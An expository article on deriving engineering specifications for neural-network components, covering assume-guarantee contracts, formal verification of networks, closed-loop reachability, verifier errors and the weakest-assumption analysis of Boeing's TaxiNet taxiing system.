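# Extracting engineering specifications from machine-learning components

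## What a component specification is and why learned components lack one

A component specification is a statement of what one part of a system does and under what conditions. Engineers rely on specifications to build large systems from parts they did not make. The designer of a braking system, for example, takes the wheel-speed sensor's accuracy from its data sheet and allows for that much error, without having to work out the sensor's physics again. Learned components, many of them neural networks, come without such a data sheet because their makers trained them on examples instead of designing them from written requirements. These components estimate positions from camera images, recognise pedestrians or choose manoeuvres. Extracting a specification means working one out afterwards from the component itself, the system around it or records of its behaviour. The methods come from formal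 verification (mathematical proof that a system meets stated requirements), control theory and statistics.

### Contracts

An imperfect part is usable if its error has a known bound. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 mph. A driver who keeps the needle at least 5 mph below the speed limit will never speed. If s is the true speed, r the reading, v = r − s the error and L the speed limit, then the driver ensures r ≤ L − 5 and the error bound gives v ≥ −5, so s = r − v ≤ L. The argument does not depend on how the speedometer works inside.

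The accuracy a specification guarantees depends on the conditions. For example, a US rule for buses and trucks, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 393.82 Speedometer* (2005), requires speedometers to be accurate within 5 mph at 50 mph. The rule covers only that speed, so a driver in a 30 mph zone can't rely on it for the same accuracy.

A contract, written C = (A, G) in *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022), pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G about its behaviour. The component meets the contract if G holds whenever its surroundings satisfy A. If A fails, the contract requires nothing of the component. The idea began with the logic that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed for proving programs correct. Bertrand Meyer later built it into the programming language Eiffel, and researchers have since extended it to systems that combine software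 with physical machinery.

Two operations make contracts useful for design. Refinement settles when one part may replace another: the new part must assume no more than the old one and guarantee no less. A speedometer accurate to 3 mph at all speeds up to 100 mph can replace one accurate to 5 mph at speeds up to 80 mph. The reverse swap is unsafe. Formally, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) when

A′ ⊆ A and G ∪ ¬A ⊆ G′ ∪ ¬A′.

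Here each letter stands for a set of possible behaviours, and ¬A is the set of behaviours that break the assumption. The second condition includes ¬A and ¬A′ because a component has no requirements to meet once its assumption has failed.

Composition gives the contract of two parts working together. If each guarantee is first widened to include the cases where its assumption fails, the composite guarantee is G ∩ G′ and the composite assumption is (A ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(G ∩ G′). The last term removes from the joint assumption whatever the parts supply to each other. The driver assumes an error of at most 5 mph and the speedometer guarantees it, so the pair needs only the speedometer's own condition, the range of speeds. Incer Romeo describes how a manufacturer can use this in a supply chain by splitting the contract for the whole product into smaller ones, checking that their composition refines the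 original, and handing each to a separate supplier. If every supplier meets its contract, the assembled product meets the original.

The simplest proof rule built on these ideas is the assume-guarantee rule. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains component M and satisfies A also satisfies property P. The rule is then:

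from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

If M₁ meets P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A unconditionally, then the two together meet P. (The sign ∥ means that the parts run together, and "true" means that no assumption is necessary.) Engineers can therefore analyse each part separately, which matters because the number of combined states grows very quickly. When each part relies on the other, engineers need more elaborate rules that use induction, for instance over time steps, to avoid circular reasoning.

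### Why a trained network has no contract

An automatic braking system shows where the rule becomes hard to apply. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) separates the brakes and vehicle from a camera network that classifies traffic lights. The desired property is that the vehicle stops within 3 seconds when the light is red. An engineer can write a contract for the brakes and vehicle directly: if the incoming signal is "red", the velocity reaches zero within 3 seconds. The proof also needs a matching statement for the network, that it outputs "red" whenever the light ahead is red. That statement has to be about camera images. There are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, and no known formula identifies those that show a red light.

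The developers could build the network without such a formula because they used labelled examples as the requirement. They collected images, labelled each with the right answer, and ran a procedure that adjusted the network's weights until its outputs matched most of the labels.

A more careful team would not have avoided this problem. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and point to evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part. Developers turn to learning largely because of this difficulty, so learned components tend to be used where a specification is hardest to write.

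Salay and Czarnecki think the training set cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases, while a training set is finite, may not be representative, and often contains few of the rare situations that matter most for safety. The network's agreement with its training data also verifies little, because training forced that agreement. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues instead that the dataset must count as part of the specification, because explicit items alone cannot bridge the gap between a concept such as "human" and the pixels of an image. The two positions are closer than they look, because the white paper uses data to complement explicit items and makes the completeness of the result depend on the data being representative, which Salay and Czarnecki say nobody can take for granted. Examples can specify what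 a network should do at the sampled points, but something else has to cover the inputs in between.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, still applies when a component lacks a specification. The standard lists 83 software methods, and they weighted the verification and testing methods by how strongly it recommends each. Only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods apply to a component with no specification, even if engineers can read its implementation. If the component has a specification but its implementation is unreadable, 97% of the testing methods and 26% of the verification methods apply. A specification would therefore help testing a great deal even if the network stayed opaque. These scores rest on their judgement of which methods apply, and tools that prove properties of networks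 have improved since 2018.

Conventional software can lack a contract too. In *Contract discovery from black-box components*, Sharma, Byun and colleagues (2018) observe that the compiled code is often the only definitive source on how third-party software behaves. They propose to recover the contract by symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and collects the conditions under which each path is taken. Recovering a contract from a neural network is harder, because a program's paths usually reflect a programmer's decisions and a network's weights do not.

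The problem has persisted through several generations of networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) puts the "specification bottleneck" first among its challenges, describing safety requirements as scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unstated human expectations.

### The closed loop

Many of the systems in this field share one structure. At each time step the system has a state x, such as a vehicle's position and heading, and four things happen around it:

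- Perception produces an output y = g(x) + v, where g(x) is what a perfect sensor would report and v is the perception error.
- The controller computes a command u = h(y).
- The dynamics carry the system to its next state, x′ = f(x, u).
- Perception then starts again from x′.

Substitution gives x′ = f(x, h(g(x) + v)). Engineers have code for h and equations for f, and they chose which quantities g should report, but they have no description of v. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) makes the same reduction by treating the camera and the learned map behind it as a "virtual sensor" with an error bound. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, swap the letters g and h and add the environment (lighting, fog, rain) as a second input to perception. They note that with a reasonable error bound, many standard methods could be used to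 prove stability and safety. The two vision networks in their cruise-control system, Yolo for vehicles and LaneNet for lane markings, have no such bound.

The error v depends on the state and the weather, so it can't be treated as ordinary sensor noise that averages out. The same scene can produce the same error many times in a row, and each error affects the vehicle's motion and therefore the next image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) models a taxiing aircraft whose steering angle is −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, where p̂ is the estimated distance from the centre line and θ̂ is the estimated heading error. Suppose the heading estimate is perfect but the position estimate is always 3 metres too high. When the aircraft is parallel to the centre line, the steering angle is zero only where p̂ = 0, which corresponds to a true position of −3 metres, so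 the controller holds the aircraft 3 metres off the line even though it applies the steering law correctly.

A natural contract for perception in such a loop is that the error v stays inside a set V for every state in a set X and every condition in the operating domain (the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work). The hard part is finding an X, a domain and a V for which this is both true and useful.

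### The running example: TaxiNet

Boeing has developed an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its perception component is a neural network called TaxiNet. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a 24-layer network that takes a 360-by-200-pixel colour image and returns the aircraft's cross-track error, which is its distance from the centre line in metres, and its heading error, which is its angle to that line in degrees. A controller turns these into steering commands.

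Boeing supplied two safety limits for the whole system. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line to remain on the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees because the aircraft becomes hard to manoeuvre beyond that.

The requirement on the aircraft fits in one line, but there is no requirement on the network. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) sets out a scheme from requirements engineering, due to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, that shows where the gap is. Under this scheme, facts about the domain (D) and the specification of the machine (S) must together imply the requirement (R), written D, S ⊨ R. For TaxiNet, R is the pair of limits, and D includes the way the aircraft responds to steering. The controller's part of S is available as code, but the network's part is missing.

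The developers do have test results. On 11,108 images from Boeing, the mean absolute error was 1.185 metres for position and 7.86 degrees for heading. Both are small compared with 8 metres and 35 degrees, but a mean does not limit individual errors, and some position errors could still be many metres. The mean also depends on which images are tested. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) sorted headings into a few ranges and found that TaxiNet chose the right range for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones.

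### Three strengths of specification

Statements about a learned component differ in how much behavior they rule out. The strongest kind is true for all inputs in a stated set. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu give one for a network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For every input within a distance of 0.28 from a given point (on rescaled inputs), the network's advice is "clear of conflict". A solver proved this for the whole region, including inputs that nobody had tried. A taxiing benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* has a similar form. The property to be checked is that a controller's output stays within a margin of a linear formula. The network receives two state variables and two numbers that drive an image generator, so "all inputs" means all images the generator can produce, which may not include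 everything a real camera would see. Statements of this kind usually have such a limitation, because somebody has to be able to write the set down.

A statement that holds with a given probability is weaker, but it can be obtained for real images. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) constructs one for a quadcopter's vision system, in the form of a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that used this set landed the quadcopter safely, while a baseline without it failed. For TaxiNet, the closed-loop study estimates that when the true heading is in the middle of three ranges, the network reports that range with probability 0.675. Such an estimate relies on the assumptions that the test images are representative and that the mix of inputs does not change over time. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) loosens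 the second assumption by dividing the operating domain into situations, such as rain with high wind at night, and giving each its own probabilistic guarantee. A single failure rate for all situations can hide poor performance in one of them.

The weakest statement is that the component behaved correctly on the tests. Testing is very good at finding faults, because one bad run can refute a specification. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched automatically for conditions that made Boeing's taxiing system fail, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway entirely. Retraining on the results removed several of the failure cases. But no number of good runs guarantees that the next one will be good. The computer scientist Sayan Mitra told Quanta Magazine that people test until "they've exhausted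 their resources and patience".

The assume-guarantee rule, as written above, works only with the strongest kind of guarantee. If M₂ ensures A only with some probability, the conclusion also holds only with some probability, and calculating that probability requires further assumptions, for instance about whether errors on successive images are independent.

### Ways of obtaining a specification

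Engineers have five main ways to obtain a specification for a learned component. They can prove bounds on its outputs from the network's weights. They can work backwards from the controller and the dynamics to find what the system needs from perception, ideally the least demanding requirement, called the weakest assumption. They can test the component on data with known answers and derive a bound from its errors. They can extract readable rules or a short program from the network and reason about those. Finally, they can surround the component with conventional code that checks its inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a fallback when a limit is broken, so that the combination meets a specification even if the network alone does not.

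## Proving output bounds from the network's weights

A trained network has no specification, but its weights fix its output for every possible input. Researchers in formal verification therefore treat the network as a large formula. They choose a set of inputs and prove that every output the network can give for those inputs lies within a set called an input-output envelope. The proof covers infinitely many inputs at once. It needs no test data and no assumption about how often each input will occur, so it holds equally for rare and common inputs.

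### Intervals and splitting

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a very common building block in neural networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives y ∈ [−1, 2].

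This bound is sound, meaning that no possible output lies outside it, but it is too wide. An output of −1 would require both x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 1, and no allowed pair of inputs satisfies both equations. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if their inputs could vary separately.

Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the error. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies in [0, 2]. If x₁ < x₂, the subtracted ReLU is zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which also lies in [0, 2]. These cases cover every input, so the envelope is [0, 2]. It can't be tighter, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) give 0 and 2.

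### Linear relaxation

Splitting on every neuron whose input can take either sign is impractical in a larger network. Each one doubles the number of cases, so 300 could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. The most successful tools start with linear relaxation, which needs less computation and replaces each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below it. The best-known linear relaxation methods belong to a family called CROWN.

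Over the interval [−1, 1], ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its endpoints, and above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so only the ReLU of x₁ − x₂ needs replacing. Its upper line gives a lower bound on y:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

Its lower line gives an upper bound:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) − α(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − α)x₁ + (1 + α)x₂ ≤ 2.

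The envelope is now [−1/2, 2], which removes half of the excess without splitting. It is tighter because x₁ and x₂ stay in the formula until the last step, so terms can cancel.

In a deep network the same substitution runs backwards from the output, layer by layer. At each neuron the method uses the upper or the lower line according to the sign of the coefficient in front of it. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the result for a network π and an input set X as

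W̲x + b̲ ≤ π(x) ≤ W̄x + b̄ for every x in X.

A computer can find the extreme values of these linear functions over a box directly, by setting each input to one end of its range according to the sign of its weight. The slopes α can be chosen freely, and a version called α-CROWN adjusts them to make the final bound as tight as possible. In the small example, every α gives the same upper bound of 2, but in deeper networks the choice can change the bound a great deal. These calculations are matrix arithmetic, so they run fast on graphics processors.

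### Branch and bound

Branch and bound first uses linear relaxation to bound the output over the whole input set. If that bound doesn't settle the property, the verifier splits the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing the sign of one neuron, and bounds each part again. The search ends when the verifier has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one. In the example, proving the weaker bound y ≥ −0.6 takes no splits, while proving y ≥ 0 takes one.

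Each split also adds a sign condition, which ordinary bound propagation does not use. Suppose the quantity of interest in the branch x₁ ≥ x₂ is x₁ − x₂. Its minimum over the whole square is −1. β-CROWN uses the sign condition by subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) for some β ≥ 0. The subtracted term is never negative in this branch, so the minimum of what remains is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the two terms cancel, and the bound rises from −1 to the correct value of 0.

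For ReLU networks, branch and bound can be complete: given enough time and exact arithmetic, it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change. If K is a Lipschitz constant for a network f, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′. Evaluating the network once, at x, therefore bounds the output throughout a neighbourhood of x.

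Distance here means the largest change in any single input. Every point of the example's square is within 0.5 of the centre (0.5, 0.5), where y = 1. The output is 2x₂ where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ where x₁ < x₂, so it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. With K = 2 the envelope is 1 ± 2 × 0.5, or [0, 2], which is the exact output range. But finding the smallest K is itself hard for a large network, and the usual shortcut is to multiply together a bound for each layer. Here each of the two layers can double a change, which gives K = 4 and the envelope [−1, 3], wider than the range from plain intervals.

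Lipschitz bounds can cover the gaps that testing alone leaves between test points. The number of tests needed depends on the number of input dimensions. If each test covers a neighbourhood of radius 0.05, 100 tests cover the unit square, but a ten-dimensional unit cube needs 10 billion. The method is therefore infeasible for camera images without a much simpler description of the inputs.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

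The field's standard test case is a set of 45 networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. These networks suit formal proof unusually well because an engineer can define the input set directly in physical quantities. One of the original properties, for example, requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft that carries the system.

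Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked such properties with a modified form of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Their solver gives each neuron separate variables for its input and output, and lets them temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one neuron at a time, and splits into cases only when repairs to the same neuron keep failing. This avoided most of the case splits, but verification in the original experiments still took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

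The same problems are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included 186 of them with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved every one. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The counterexamples are as useful as the proofs for writing a specification, because they show where a contract would have guaranteed a property the network doesn't have.

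### What current verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
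|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisory scores over regions of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | Stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings nearly satisfy physical and operating limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Reworded sentences keep the same class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Image keeps its class under small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
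| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, and their designers had already reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. The traffic-sign networks classify up to 96% of German test images correctly, but no tool proved that any image would keep its class under the permitted changes.

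The 94% is not the chance of success on a new network, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the networks, properties and time limits. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could solve, which lowers the figure. Other benchmarks are easy enough that nearly every tool solves them.

Image classifiers trained specifically to be provable give a better indication of what an engineer can expect. One such classifier for the ten-class image set CIFAR-10 is right on 83.5% of test images. For 66.0%, the verifier can also prove that the answer stays right when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Provable robustness therefore lowers accuracy, and the loss grows steeply with the size of the input set. Of 60,000 such problems, 2,994 were still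 unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

Most of these image properties are local, meaning that each covers only small changes to one recorded image. An engineer would want a much stronger contract for TaxiNet, one that covers every image the camera could take. A proof around one of Boeing's 11,108 images shows that tiny pixel changes to that image cannot greatly change the position estimate, but it does not cover images from the next stretch of taxiway. Proofs that cover a whole operating domain are more common for controllers, whose inputs are a few physical quantities.

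### Reachability in the closed loop

Many learned controllers take a few state variables, such as position and speed, and return a command. For these controllers, verifiers can prove that the whole system stays safe over a given period. They start from a set of possible initial states and compute a reachable set for each later time, which contains every state the system could then be in. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over that period. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed sets may be larger than the true ones.

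The calculation has to cover both the network and the vehicle's dynamics. A Taylor model does this by describing the current state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that contains all accumulated error. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the α,β-CROWN team, adds linear bounds on the network's command to such a model, then follows the vehicle's equations of motion to the next control step. The polynomial preserves the dependencies between variables, which plain intervals would lose.

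Verisig, a tool for networks with smooth neurons, turns the network into a differential equation. It can do this because of a property of the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The function g(t) = σ(tz) equals 1/2 at t = 0, satisfies dg/dt = z·g(1 − g), and reaches σ(z) at t = 1. Software built to analyse physical systems can then handle the neurons and the vehicle in the same way. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, passes star sets, which are regions bounded by flat faces, through a ReLU network layer by layer. For an exact answer, it splits a set wherever a neuron's input can have either sign.

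These methods have verified useful properties of small systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 12 closed-loop benchmarks. In one, a car with a neural cruise controller follows another car that suddenly brakes. For 5 seconds, the controller must keep a gap of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its car's speed. The tool CORA proved in about 3 seconds that the controller does so for all starting positions and speeds in the stated ranges. It also proved that a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches its target height and stays there. CORA proved the required property in 14 of 23 problems and found violations in 7. One of the 14 proofs succeeded only after CORA's developers shrank the set of starting states.

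In a benchmark for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, networks issue climb or descent advisories once a second, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder over ten steps. With a pilot who always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proved this separation for initial vertical speeds of −19.5 and −22.5 feet per second and found violations at −25.5 and −28.5. With a pilot who always picks the worst acceleration, only −19.5 was safe. Each proven result can be written as a contract, with the initial speed and the pilot's behaviour as the assumption and the separation as the guarantee.

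Long time horizons are the main difficulty, because each step adds some error to the computed set. When CORA analysed a spacecraft docking over 40 seconds, simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set grew until it was useless. Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool, CLIPPER, and five others on a discrete-time version of that benchmark, and none solved it. CLIPPER treats the network and the dynamics over all time steps as one formula and applies branch and bound to it. It can split on a state halfway through the run as well as on a neuron. On a benchmark where a small vehicle steers towards a goal, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 and 16,348 for two earlier tools that encode the problem for a general-purpose optimiser. CORA took 13 seconds, but CLIPPER could handle some larger systems that CORA could not.

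Another approach is to verify a route one segment at a time. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* for a simulated racing car that steers by laser distance measurements. They divided tracks into five kinds of segment and trained a separate controller for each. For each kind, they used Verisig to prove that a car entering through one region of states leaves through another without hitting a wall. They also showed that each exit region leads safely into the entry region of any following segment. Together these proofs cover tracks of any length made from the five kinds of segment, while each reachability calculation stays short.

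A third option is to find an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. Engineers then have to check only that no single step breaks it and that it excludes unsafe states. VNN-COMP 2026 had 12 problems of this kind, where the network being checked already contained the dynamics and the controller. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and refuting six. The systems had two to six state variables, and Ivanov and colleagues point out that finding an invariant can become intractable in larger systems.

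### Computational complexity

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The problem is this hard because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c". With true written as 1 and false as 0, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 otherwise. Two more neurons per variable, combined as ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), give zero when x is 0 or 1 and a positive number in between. Input values in [0, 1] that make all these terms zero are a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that can always decide whether such values exist can also solve 3-SAT.

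Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a stronger reason for pessimism. It held that 3-SAT with n variables needs time exponential in n, and the encoding above would carry that over to exact verification. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than 2 to the power cn for every fixed c above zero. Arguments that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support, but NP-completeness still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis. The new algorithm doesn't automatically speed up verifiers, because translating a network with real-valued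 weights into 3-SAT can produce a formula with far more variables than the network has neurons.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. Engineers also don't usually need an exact answer. Linear relaxation gives a loose envelope in polynomial time, and that envelope is a good specification if the rest of the system can tolerate it.

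They can also choose networks that are easier to verify. One of the closed-loop benchmarks compares two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states instead of single points. For a new system, changing the training may help more than improving the verifier.

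### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They found inputs to a pretrained network that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks whose weights made another verifier give wrong results.

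The same problem appeared in the competitions, though no one was looking for it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. The tolerance raised the number of wrong or unsupported answers from 2 to 20 for CORA and from none to 19 for NNV. For the 2026 competition, the organisers specified the software that decides whether a counterexample is valid. This makes the scoring repeatable but does not establish what the network would do on an aircraft's own processor.

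For most engineering uses, a safety margin can account for rounding error. If the position estimate must stay within 8 metres, a proof that it stays within 7.9 metres leaves far more room than ordinary rounding needs, provided that someone has bounded the rounding error for that network and processor. The tool PyRAT can include rounding in its bounds when it runs on a CPU. Engineers can also analyse networks that use integers, or check the program code itself with general software verifiers. A guessed margin would not protect against weights designed to exploit rounding, as in Jia and Rinard's construction.

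Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. A false proof counts as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than any other tool. Nobody refuted them, but the benchmark's designers had excluded cases with known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The 77 extra proofs need independent confirmation before an engineer relies on them.

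Proof certificates can supply that confirmation. Alongside its verdict, the verifier writes out a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the claim y ≥ 0 in the small example, the certificate needs only the split and one line for each case:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂, and twice the inequality x₂ ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, then y = x₁ + x₂, and the sum of x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.

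A checker can confirm these lines with exact fractions, without trusting the program that found them. This matters more as AI systems begin to write verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with an AI coding tool. It had no recorded wrong answers, but nobody should have to rely on that record. The organisers name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that work on formalising networks in proof assistants, which check every step of a mathematical argument, has so far developed separately from the mainstream tools. A certificate over the real numbers does not account for rounding errors, so an engineer also needs the margin.

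### Stating the property

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and limited expressivity among the current challenges. Until 2026, the competition's standard format for properties could not relate two networks or compare a network's outputs for two different inputs. It also lacked trigonometric functions, so the developers of the power-grid benchmark built the physical equations into the network. A new version of the format removes several of these limits, and one new benchmark already contains 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks. These properties require an output to move in a consistent direction as an input increases. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

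No format can define the set of images a camera might produce, and an image generator like the one in the taxiing benchmark is only a partial substitute. Someone also has to choose the bound. A verifier can prove that TaxiNet's position error stays below 2 metres on some set of images, or find an image where it doesn't, but the weights don't show whether 2 metres is small enough to keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

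## Deriving the required behaviour from the rest of the system

How accurate TaxiNet needs to be depends on the rest of the system. An error of 2 metres may be harmless when the aircraft is near the centre line but send it off the taxiway when it is near the edge. Engineers can work out which errors are dangerous from the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, without looking inside the network. They let the network's output take any value, find the values that would lead to a failure, and forbid those. This gives a requirement that the network may or may not meet.

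### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied this idea to TaxiNet. In their assume-guarantee rule, M₁ is the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, and M₂ is the camera and the network. They modelled M₁ as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states connected by labelled steps. M₁ and M₂ share only two kinds of label, the aircraft's true state and the network's estimate of it.

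Their smallest model divides position into three ranges (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line) and heading into three (left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees). That makes nine possible estimates. For each estimate, the controller commands the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right. A turn shifts the heading by one range, and an aircraft that then points left or right also moves one position range to that side. The run fails if the aircraft would go beyond the outermost range of position or heading.

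Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked that the aircraft never fails when every estimate is correct. A failure at that stage would have meant a fault in the controller, and they found none. The algorithm for the weakest assumption then has five steps:

1. Combine the model with the complement of the safety property, a small machine that moves to an error state as soon as a run breaks the property. Hide all labels except the true states and the estimates.
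2. Propagate the error backwards. If a hidden step or an update of the true state can lead from some state to the error state, that state counts as an error too. The propagation stops at estimates, because the network could have given a different one.
3. Make the machine deterministic. The same sequence of labels may lead to several states, so the algorithm merges them into one set. If the set contains the error state, the whole set counts as an error, since that sequence doesn't guarantee safety.
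4. Complete the machine. Where a state has no step for some label, add one that leads to a new "sink" state. The controller and aircraft never produce these sequences, so there is no reason to forbid them.
5. Remove the error state and every step into it. The sequences that remain are the ones the assumption allows.

Suppose the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, but the network estimates that it is on the right and pointing left. The controller goes straight, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The network can't affect what happens after its estimate, so backward propagation marks every state after the estimate as an error. The state just before the estimate is not marked, because a correct estimate would have produced a left turn.

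An older version of the algorithm, written for ordinary software, propagated errors only through hidden steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues added updates of the true state because the aircraft keeps moving even when the network's estimate of its position is wrong.

When both true states and estimates are visible, the result is the "weakest" assumption that guarantees safety. They proved that the whole system is then safe if and only if M₂ satisfies the assumption, so a stricter requirement would reject some safe networks and a looser one would accept some unsafe ones. However, the theorem applies to the model, and a real aircraft doesn't move sideways by exactly one range at a time.

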